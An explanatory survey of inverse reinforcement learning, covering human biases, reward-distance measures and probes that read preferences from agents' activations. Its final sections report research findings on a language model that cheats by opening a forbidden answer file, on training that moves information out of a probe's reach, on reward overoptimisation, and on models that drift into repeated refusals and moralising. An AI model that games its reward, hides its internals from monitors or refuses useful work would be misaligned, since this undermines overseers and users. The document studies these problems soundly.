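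One way to reduce that risk is to include several biases in the model and estimate their strengths along with the preferences, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does for language models playing games. But the analyst still has to think of each bias in advance.

### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can lead an observer to strange conclusions about what a person wants. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that inferred this might delete the draft so that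 the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore train a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. When the rewards are known, they can adjust the network to match people's behaviour. They can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matches the behaviour. They combine these two operations in different ways, depending on what they assume.

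**Some rewards are known.** The network first learns how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then freeze the network and use it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

**The person is close to optimal.** No rewards are known, so the network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner. The researchers use the network to estimate the rewards in 8,000 tasks, then adjust the network and those estimates together to fit the person's behaviour.

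Both versions also assume that the person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

They tested the method on 12 simulated people in grid worlds. The first six were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine would collect by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over each group.

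| Model of the person | Without random errors | With random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, person assumed close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no bias assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |

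Learning the planner roughly matches the better of the two fixed assumptions within each group. It does clearly better only for people who make random errors, and only when some rewards are known. Its main advantage is that the observer doesn't have to know in advance which assumption suits the person. As Shah also explained to Filan, the version with no known rewards fails without its initial training on a perfect planner. Without that training, it collected only about 3% of the maximum reward.

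Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their results support this for people who make no random errors. The exact algorithm assumed no bias, yet it did better than the learned planners for all six of these people. The reason may be that a biased person who reaches the best square still shows the observer where it is. But the exact algorithm did far worse for people who make random errors, because it could not account well for their mistakes. The results don't include an exact algorithm that allows for random errors, which would have been the fairest comparison. Better networks would also reduce the loss from approximate planning.

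A machine would rarely have data from 7,000 tasks in which a person's exact goal is known. Experimenters can create such tasks by paying people to reach a stated goal, but people may plan differently when working for money than when choosing dinner.

### People who are still learning what they like

The diner may also have spent 20 evenings on doughnuts because they are new in town and trying things out. The methods so far assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same throughout the data, which isn't true of a newcomer.

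*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses a version of Bayesian IRL that drops this assumption. For each candidate reward function, the observer simulates a learner with those rewards, gives it the person's experiences, and checks whether it would have acted as the person did. The observer has to know the learning rule and see what happened after each choice.

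An observer can sometimes learn more about preferences from a person who doesn't know the odds than from one who does. Suppose that one button gives an apple and another gives a banana, but the results are swapped half the time. The choice of button then makes no difference, so a person who knows the odds reveals nothing by choosing. Now suppose that a newcomer presses a button, gets an apple and assumes that the button gives apples. If the fruit they like is worth 1 to them, the other fruit is worth −1, and β is 2, they will press the same button again 88% of the time if they like apples and 12% of the time if they like bananas. Seeing them press it again raises the probability that they like apples from 50% to 88%.

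In a simulated grid world with 25 possible reward functions, learners revealed more about their reward function than people with a fixed policy when β was 2, but less when β was 10. After 181 demonstrations from a learner, an observer who assumed the person was fully trained gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. An observer who knew that the person was learning still did well in most cases, even with some details of the learning rule wrong.

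Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee while assuming much less about how the person learns. They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For example, if a diner's total regret after T evenings is at most √T, their average regret per evening is at most 0.1 over 100 evenings and 0.01 over 10,000.

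To find the best option, the observer can guess each evening that it is wherever the diner went last time. Each guess after the first loses what the diner lost the evening before, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the diner does. The same method works for sequences of decisions if the observer remembers the person's last action in each state, with a total extra loss of at most 1 per state.

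The observer can't recover the rest of the reward function in this way. A diner who goes to the café every evening from the first may value the café at 1 and everywhere else at 0, or may value every restaurant in town equally. The diner has no regret in either case, and watching more evenings wouldn't help the observer tell the two cases apart. Whatever the observer guesses, its error won't shrink in at least one of them. Knowing the best option may be enough to book dinner, but it doesn't help the observer choose another restaurant when the café is full.

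The observer can learn more from a person who keeps making Boltzmann-rational errors, provided that the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take p(a), the share of past choices that went to option a, and treat it as if it came from a person who had finished learning:

r(a) = (1/β) · [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options]

They prove that the average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero, even though the early choices came from someone who didn't yet know what they liked. Suppose the diner splits the first 20 evenings equally between the café and the doughnut shop, then goes to the café on 70 of the next 80. With β at 1, the later evenings alone give an estimate that the café is worth ln 7, or 1.95, more than the doughnuts. The full count of 80 and 20 gives only 1.39. But if the diner keeps choosing the café 7 to 1 until evening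 1,000, the estimate rises to about 1.88, because the first 20 evenings are then only 2% of the data.

This guarantee requires a known β and applies only after the person has tried every option. It also weakens as the person chooses the least popular option less often, since the observer then has few choices to estimate its value from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, a bound without this last weakness for a measure that compares policies instead of rewards. They also note that real people may never learn the true values, as their model requires them to.

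These results are compatible with the finding that learners can reveal more than experts, because the observer knows different things in each case. Giles and Chan give the observer the person's learning rule and the result of every choice, so each change of behaviour is evidence about their preferences. A no-regret guarantee limits only how much the person loses, and someone can meet it without ever trying a second restaurant.

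*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form of IRL for animals whose rewards switch or drift over time. The researchers used it to identify a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and to trace how other mice's internal rewards changed as they learned a labyrinth. The models predicted held-out actions, but accurate prediction doesn't settle whether a mouse came to want something different or learned where to get what it had always wanted. The same question arises for a diner who gradually gives up doughnuts. If their tastes changed, the early visits reflected what they wanted at the time. If they were still learning, the early visits were experiments, and an assistant that treated them as preferences would choose doughnuts for them too often.

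## Testing an inferred reward function

The usual way to check a fitted model is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. For an inferred reward function, the held-back data are other actions by the same person. A model that passes this test may still be wrong about what the person wants. For example, a β of 1 and a β of −1 fit the diner's 80-20 split equally well, and would predict the next 100 evenings equally well too.

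### Why good prediction is a weak test

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a correct account of someone's goals can even predict worse than an incorrect one. In their example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Suppose this is a student who revises for 99 days and then sits an exam:

| Model of the student | Prediction | Days predicted correctly |
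|---|---|---|
| enjoys revising | revises every day | 99 |
| wants to pass, exam on day 100 | revises for 99 days, then sits the exam | 100 |
| wants to pass, exam on day 98 | revises for 97 days, sits the exam, then rests | 97 |

The third model is right about what the student wants and only two days off on the exam date, but it scores lower on accuracy than the first model, in which the student revises for pleasure. An analyst who chose between them by that score would pick the wrong one. Offering the student a way to qualify without the exam would reveal the mistake. The student would stop revising, but the first model predicts that they would carry on.

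One could object that details of the student's revision would reveal the goal, for example if they study only the chapters on the syllabus. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built on it. The data may also be incomplete. An internet company may have records of someone reading course notes every evening but no record of the exam.

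More data doesn't necessarily correct a wrong model. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper, and finishing early is slightly better. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but Alice writes it on the last. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to random errors, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

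### Comparing two reward functions

In a benchmark, the researcher knows the true reward function and can compare the inferred one with it directly. The obvious measure is ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The crossroads map shows why it misleads:

| Reward function | Left, to the doughnuts | Right | Go on, to the café | Turn back | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
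|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Shaped | 8 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Tastes swapped | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

The shaped reward function from the earlier section leads to the same behaviour as the true reward function, but it is six times as far from the true one as a reward function that sends the diner to the wrong restaurant. Scale also makes distance misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a huge distance without changing any decision, and two reward functions with tiny rewards can be very close even if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

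The last column uses a measure from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, which removes these irrelevant differences first. One version works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as "turn right, then go on". For each action, calculate how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. This removes shaping and redistribution.
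2. Divide the results by their overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take the ordinary distance between the two standardised reward functions and halve it.

A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. For both the true and the shaped reward functions, the first step gives −1 for turning left, −1.9 for turning back and 0 for the other two actions, so the distance between them is 0. For the reward function with the tastes swapped, the first step gives 2.8 for turning left and −1.52 for turning back.

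STARC distance also limits how much harm the inferred reward function can do. Suppose a machine switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the inferred reward function rates π₂ at least as highly. If J is a policy's value under the true reward function, and d is the STARC distance, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (highest J − lowest J) · d

This is a regret bound, where U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of the measure, but not on the two reward functions. If U were 2 and d were 0.05, the switch could lose at most 10% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that at least one switch that the inferred reward function favours has a loss of at least some fixed multiple of d, so a large distance means that a harmful switch exists.

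An earlier measure, EPIC, comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It removes shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over states and actions that the analyst chooses:

C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + average of [γ · r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γ · r(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The analyst then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so EPIC can bound the regret of the best policies even in an untested environment, if the sample covers the steps those policies take.

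However, EPIC doesn't remove redistribution, so two reward functions that rank all policies identically in one environment can have an EPIC distance close to 1. Skalse and colleagues count this as a defect, and it is one if the environment will stay the same. But if the odds of the surprise dish may change, the two reward functions for it are different, and a measure should distinguish them. To use STARC for a new environment, an analyst must know that environment's transition probabilities or be able to sample steps from it.

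Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. STARC was harder to estimate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, where the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. It still ranked five reward functions in the expected order.

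The estimated distance between two reward functions also depends on which steps the analyst samples. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function for a maze, called Mirage, that equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from random wandering, but 0.40 on a mixture of random and expert steps, which reached the far side more often.

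### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Some errors in the behavioural model matter little. If an observer assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, every inferred reward is half the right size, but the ranking of policies is unchanged. AIhub summarises proofs that the optimality model is highly sensitive to error, that Boltzmann rationality is robust to at least moderate error, and that maximum causal entropy lies between them. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

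To see what a wrong discount factor does, return to the Boltzmann-rational diner with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. The observer sees them turn right 73% of the time at the crossroads and go on to the café 87% of the time from the side street. These figures mean that turning right is worth 1 more than turning left, and going on is worth 1.9 more than turning back. Suppose the observer knows that walking has no reward or penalty, and so needs only two numbers, c for the café and d for the doughnuts:

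γ · c − d = 1  and  c − γ² · c = 1.9

The answer depends on the γ that the observer assumes. The last two columns show the results when a machine plans with the inferred rewards and the diner's real γ of 0.9.

| Assumed γ | Café | Doughnuts | Value of turning right | Value of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.91 | 11.1 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.96 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

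When γ is assumed to be 0.96, the machine takes the diner to the doughnut shop. All three rows predict the diner's turns perfectly, so testing on held-out evenings would not expose the mistake. Having the machine also plan with γ = 0.96 would not expose it either, because the machine would still turn right on this map.

The error at 0.91 is harmless here only because the observer knew that walking was free. Without that knowledge, the observer could infer rewards like the earlier −90 for turning right and 110 for the café. Those rewards fit the diner's behaviour at one discount factor but make the wrong turn best at a discount factor only 0.01 away.

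Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, provided that actions affect where the person ends up. A small error in the transition probabilities can do the same, even if it affects only one action. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If someone chooses the café on 50.1% of evenings, a slight miscount can reverse the inferred ranking. That mistake would matter little to a nearly indifferent diner, but ruling out small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards can almost cancel out.

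These are worst-case results, like those on transfer to a new environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, as the assumption about walking did for the diner. But the restricted set must still include the true reward function.

### More favourable conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also begin with a bad case, in which a behavioural model is very nearly right but the inferred reward is far off. To construct it, they give the simulated person an odd bias towards exactly the actions that the observer happens to record, which is unlikely in practice. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

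average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the reward parameters move away from the best fit. The divergence measures how far the assumed probabilities are from the real ones in the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible error, so improving models of people would steadily reduce that error.

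The bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function and strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is strong and give a simple navigation task that violates the second. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit equally well in most real problems, that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold, and that ordinary distance between rewards is a poor measure of error.

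The first objection is the most serious, because it explains why the two papers disagree. Hong and colleagues make assumptions that rule out the freedom that lets a reward of −90 for turning right fit the diner's behaviour. Their result applies to cases like the first table of discount factors, where the observer has so few unknowns that a small error in γ produces a small error in the rewards.

Their experiments are also of this kind. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, and the researchers trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. This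 result is encouraging for problems with one unknown, but it doesn't show what happens when the observer must infer a reward for every state.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

An observer may also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

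Whether such an error matters depends on which options the robot gets wrong. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether a diner likes healthy food or junk food, and considers both equally likely. With healthy tastes, the café is worth 2, a noodle bar 1, doughnuts 0 and a burger bar −1. With junk-food tastes, each of these numbers has the opposite sign. With β at 1, Bayes' rule gives:

| Choice | Real options | Options the assistant assumes | Probability of healthy tastes, real options | Probability of healthy tastes, assumed options |
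|---|---|---|---|---|
| café | café, doughnuts | café, noodle bar, doughnuts | 88% | 88% |
| doughnuts | doughnuts, burger bar | café, noodle bar, doughnuts | 73% | 12% |

In the first row, the extra option makes no difference. In the second, the diner picked the less bad of two poor options, but the assistant assumes they turned down two better ones, so it infers the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues found the same contrast in simulated grid worlds, where reaching the goal was worth a reward of 2. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot was wrong about which options the person had. When the best option was in both the person's actual set and the set the robot assumed, and one set contained the other, assuming too many options helped slightly and assuming too few did equal harm, so the errors cancelled out on average. When the best option was only in the robot's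 set, and each set also contained options missing from the other, the average regret was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The median regret was 0 in both cases, so most errors did no harm.

They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, and check with the person when a choice looks strange. But a larger set is safer only if the person could really have considered the extra options. The robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many options. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a route that avoided both the goal and the lava. The regret in that case was 0.67.

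### What simulated people hide

Nearly all these tests use simulated people, because the researcher has to know the true reward function to measure the error. Skalse and colleagues generated reward functions at random, Gleave and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic data, and the simulated people in Freedman's experiments always picked the best option open to them. Many of the bias tests in the previous section were also simulations.

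A simulated person makes only the mistakes it was programmed to make. It also has a fixed reward function by construction, so testing on simulated people can't show whether a method wrongly infers stable preferences for someone who has none. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Experiments with real people usually avoid the problem of the unknown reward by telling participants what to aim for, as in *Lunar Lander*. These experiments test whether a method can recover the instructions, which people may pursue differently from their own goals.

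### A procedure for testing

Outside a benchmark, nobody can measure the distance to the true reward function. The evidence so far suggests this procedure instead:

1. Refit the data under several behavioural models, discount factors and sets of options.
2. Keep only the conclusions that hold under all the plausible ones.
3. Train a new agent on each remaining reward function in a changed environment, and watch what it does.
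4. Inspect the rewards directly.
5. Ask the person about cases where the candidates disagree.

Over the diner's 100 evenings, the café comes out as the favourite whether the model assumes random errors, temptation or false beliefs, but the strength of the preference depends on the model. So does the conclusion that an assistant should book the café every night, because a diner who likes variety would want doughnuts on some evenings. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods, on the grounds that a large group is more likely to be right. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods make different assumptions, since ten algorithms that all assume a γ of 0.96 would agree and share the same mistake.

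The third step tests parts of the ranking that ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. If the diner ranks the café first, the noodle bar second and doughnuts third, an agent using a reward function that swaps the last two still goes to the café. The error shows only when the café is closed and the agent chooses doughnuts over the noodle bar. Gleave and colleagues ran a test like this in their maze by moving a wall. The returns below are measured by the true reward function, and those nearer to 0 are better.

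| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true one | New agent's return, original maze | New agent's return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Adversarial IRL trains an agent alongside the reward function, and those agents did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. A researcher who looked only at those agents would have approved both reward functions. The faults appeared when a new agent learned from the finished reward function, even before the wall moved. The first row is a control. A new agent can fail because its training went badly, so the researcher should check that the same training works with a reward function known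 to be good.

Direct inspection can find faults in places that no agent visits, such as the false goal in Mirage. It works better after standardising the rewards, because shaping can make a harmless reward function look alarming. In the shaped example, the reward of −10 for turning back from a side street has no effect on behaviour, though it looks like a serious error. Rewards that remain large after standardising, in states where the person was never seen, deserve more suspicion.

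The last step is most useful when the candidates predict different answers to the question. To find out whether the diner's γ is 0.9 or 0.96, an observer could offer a choice between €10 now and €10.80 one time step later. The later sum is worth €9.72 now if γ is 0.9 and €10.37 if it is 0.96, so if the diner takes the €10, γ is probably 0.9. This assumes that the diner discounts money and meals at the same rate.

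Questions like this can't settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. A reward function that values smoking could therefore pass the first three steps. If Bob then said he wished he didn't smoke, the observer would still need a normative assumption to choose between his words and his actions.

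## Extracting preferences from agents trained among people

An observer can look for human preferences inside an agent trained among people, instead of gathering more human behaviour. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, argues that an agent whose success depends on people will probably have to learn what they want, even if its goal is unrelated to their welfare. For example, an agent that people might shut down has a reason to learn what would make them do it. Such an agent will also have met far more situations than anyone could label. If it has learned to represent people's preferences, a few labelled examples may be enough to extract them from its activations.

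*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some formal support for the first step of this argument. It proves that any agent whose performance is close enough to optimal on a wide range of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. If the environment includes people, the model has to predict what they will do.

But the model may still leave out what the diner wants. A robot that earns money for each doughnut it sells has a reason to predict when the smell will tempt the diner, but not whether the diner will regret eating the doughnut the next morning.

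### What a probe can show

To test whether a network represents something, researchers usually train a probe:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record its activations, h, for each one.
2. Label some of the inputs, for example by whether the person in the scene is content.
3. Fit a small model that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe computes a score, w · h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant.
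4. Test the probe on labelled inputs that it has not seen.

Probes are commonly measured by their AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three scenes with a contented person at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two with an angry person at 0.5 and 0.2. The scene with the contented person scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

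A probe's high AUC is hard to interpret without comparing it to a similar model trained on the raw input. A network without memory computes its activations from the current input alone, so they can't contain information about a scene that the input lacks. If the probe does better than the model trained on the raw input, the network has made the information easier to extract. This advantage is largest when labels are scarce and should disappear with enough of them. A large probe may also learn to compute an answer that the network hasn't, which is one reason to prefer small probes.

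A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés and represents each applicant's gender but doesn't base its decisions on it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can test whether a network uses information by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes systematically.

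### Apples and an electric fence

In Wichers's grid world, an agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it collects too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them away, which reduces the agent's reward. A second button turns on an electric fence, which scares the human off if they reach for an apple. The agent loses reward for every step the fence is on, so it does best by turning the fence on just before the human gets angry. The colours and positions of the buttons and apples vary at random.

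The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes an image of the world and estimates the Q-value of each action. After training it, Wichers labelled a situation 0 if the human was angry or the fence had scared them away, and 1 otherwise. Wichers then used 50 examples to train small neural networks to predict these labels from either the agent's last hidden layer or one of several other inputs. The table shows their average AUC on 500 further examples. The last column uses only the number in each input that best predicted the labels.

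| Input | Neural network | Best single number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's activations | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Image | 0.80 | – |
| Agent's Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Activations of an agent that loses nothing when the human takes apples | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Image from that agent's world | 0.78 | – |
| Activations of an autoencoder | 0.60 | – |

The probe on the agent's activations ranked 7% of pairs wrongly, compared with 20% for the network given only the image. So 50 labels were not enough for that network to learn the human's mood as well as the probe did.

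Compressing the image into fewer numbers does not seem to explain the gain. The autoencoder is trained only to compress an image and rebuild it, and its activations gave the worst result, even though its reconstructions were good enough to count the apples.

Another possibility is that any agent trained in this world would learn useful features, such as where things are. To test this, Wichers trained an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples, and the advantage disappeared. Predicting the labels from the image worked about equally well in both agents' worlds, so the advantage didn't disappear because the labels were harder to predict.

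The agent's Q-values, which estimate its own future reward, are not enough to infer the human's mood. The agent computes them from activations that contain information about the mood, but much of that information is lost in the computation.

These comparisons are well chosen, but they don't show that the agent represents a preference as such. In this world the human's anger and the threat to the agent's apples nearly always go together, so the activations may represent only the threat. The agent that lost nothing from the human's anger represented it poorly, which suggests that agents learn the preferences that people can enforce. An agent might learn little about someone who is unhappy but can't affect its reward. The method also needed more than 50 labels, because Wichers used another 100 labelled examples at a time to choose each predictor's settings.

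### The follow-up

Later in 2020, Wichers and three others continued the work at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research ideas. They compared four ways of predicting the human's preferences:

- **Fine-tuning** adds new layers on top of part of the trained agent and trains the result on the labels.
- **Reduced activations** summarise the agent's activations in fewer numbers before training a predictor on them.
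- **Subnetworks** keep only those of the agent's connections that help to predict the labels.
- **A network trained on the image** makes no use of the agent and serves as the baseline.

They tested these in the grid world and in VizDoom, a research environment based on the video game *Doom*. In VizDoom the agent could move left or right and shoot. A monster stood in for the human, and its "preference" was whether it was attacking the agent or an infected marine. The predictors again had 50 training examples.

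| Method | AUC, grid world | AUC, VizDoom |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Reduced activations | 0.82 | – |
| Subnetworks | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Image only | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The best method's advantage in the grid world was only 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the original experiment, mainly because the image-only network did much better than before. The two grid worlds may have differed, since the team describes one in which the angry human turns on the fence. In VizDoom, the agent's knowledge gave no advantage. The team had also set up an environment based on *StarCraft II*, but training there was unstable and expensive. They decided the approach didn't look promising and stopped.

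### When an agent has a reason to learn about people

A reader of the results suggested that the method helps only with preferences of moderate difficulty. If a preference is too easy, a predictor can learn it from the image, and if it is too hard, such as judging whether a haiku is sublime, the agent won't learn it either. A team member agreed and said the team had chosen its environments mostly by intuition.

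The suggestion fits the grid world, where an AUC of 0.89 from the image left little room for improvement. It explains the VizDoom result less well, because an AUC of 0.82 left about as much room as in the original experiment. Researchers could also use it to explain away any failure, unless they say in advance which preferences should be of middling difficulty. Wichers's control experiment suggests a more testable condition, that the agent's reward must depend on the preference.

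No direct replication seems to have followed, but a later experiment tested a similar condition for abilities instead of preferences. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a cooking game with artificial partners. Some partners were faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup. Each agent earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards making it, but never for modelling its partner. It could tell its partner which job to do. The researchers then used linear probes to test whether they could predict each partner's speed from the agent's memory.

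At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner. Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with many partners but couldn't assign the jobs, even lower than for agents that had trained with only one partner. When the researchers swapped the partner for one with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, the agent's memory changed to match the new partner, and soup production recovered.

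This is better evidence than the follow-up provides that agents learn about others when doing so helps them. A partner's speed is also harder to see than a monster's target, because a single image can't show speed. But speed is a simple physical trait, and an agent can measure it without separating what its partner wants from what its partner does.

A model may not need to act among people to learn to represent their goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without labelling the goals. Linear probes could identify the current subgoal about 30% of the time from the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Language models may likewise learn to represent people's goals by training on text that people wrote.

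### Training on the extracted reward

Wichers hoped to use the probe to make agents serve people better, through a loop:

1. Train an agent on an imperfect reward function, such as the number of apples it collects.
2. Label a few situations by whether the people in them have what they want.
3. Train a probe to predict these labels from the agent's activations.
4. Use the probe's output as the new reward function, train the agent further and return to step 2.

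Wichers left the fourth step to future work, and the follow-up team stopped before trying it. An accurate probe may still be a poor reward function, because training pushes the agent towards situations with high scores, including those the probe scores highly by mistake. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 10 are good for people. The probe gives its top score to all 10, but also to 100 bad ones. It scores 99% of the plans correctly, yet an agent that picks a top-scoring plan at random will pick a bad one 91% of the time.

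*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which the true reward falls as the learned reward rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

Collecting new labels throughout training can stop an agent from exploiting a reward model's weaknesses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained a reward model on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. In Wichers's loop, people would similarly need to label situations that each new version of the agent gets into.

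Training in this loop also changes the activations that the probe reads, so the agent might learn to produce activations that score well without helping the human. It might also lose the knowledge that the probe relies on. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping the human content could leave the apples alone, and would then have no reason to track how many it can take before the human gets angry.

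Recent work on language models shows that the first of these problems is real but partly avoidable. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles, with the answers in a file that it was told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and it solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect on the probe depended on how they used it:

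| How the probe's score entered training | Original probe's accuracy afterwards | New probe's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| training could adjust the activations directly to lower the score | 57% | 97–98% |
| the score only changed the reward | 87–90% | 97–98% |

The original probe began at 98% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. In the first case, the information was still in the network but had moved to where the original probe couldn't read it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closer to Wichers's loop by updating its probes after every change to the model. This made the model more honest on a standard test, and a new probe could still read the property afterwards.

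Researchers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original network. The new agent can then raise its score only by changing what it does, not by changing its activations. Prasad and colleagues used this method to train a language model to correct or retract its false claims. The complete system reduced such claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from the corrections and retractions that the probes prompted, including their effect on the text that followed.

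A frozen copy doesn't stop the agent from finding behaviour that the probe scores wrongly. Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to train models to be harmless, and the results were good at first. With longer training, the models produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored very highly for harmlessness but were of little use.

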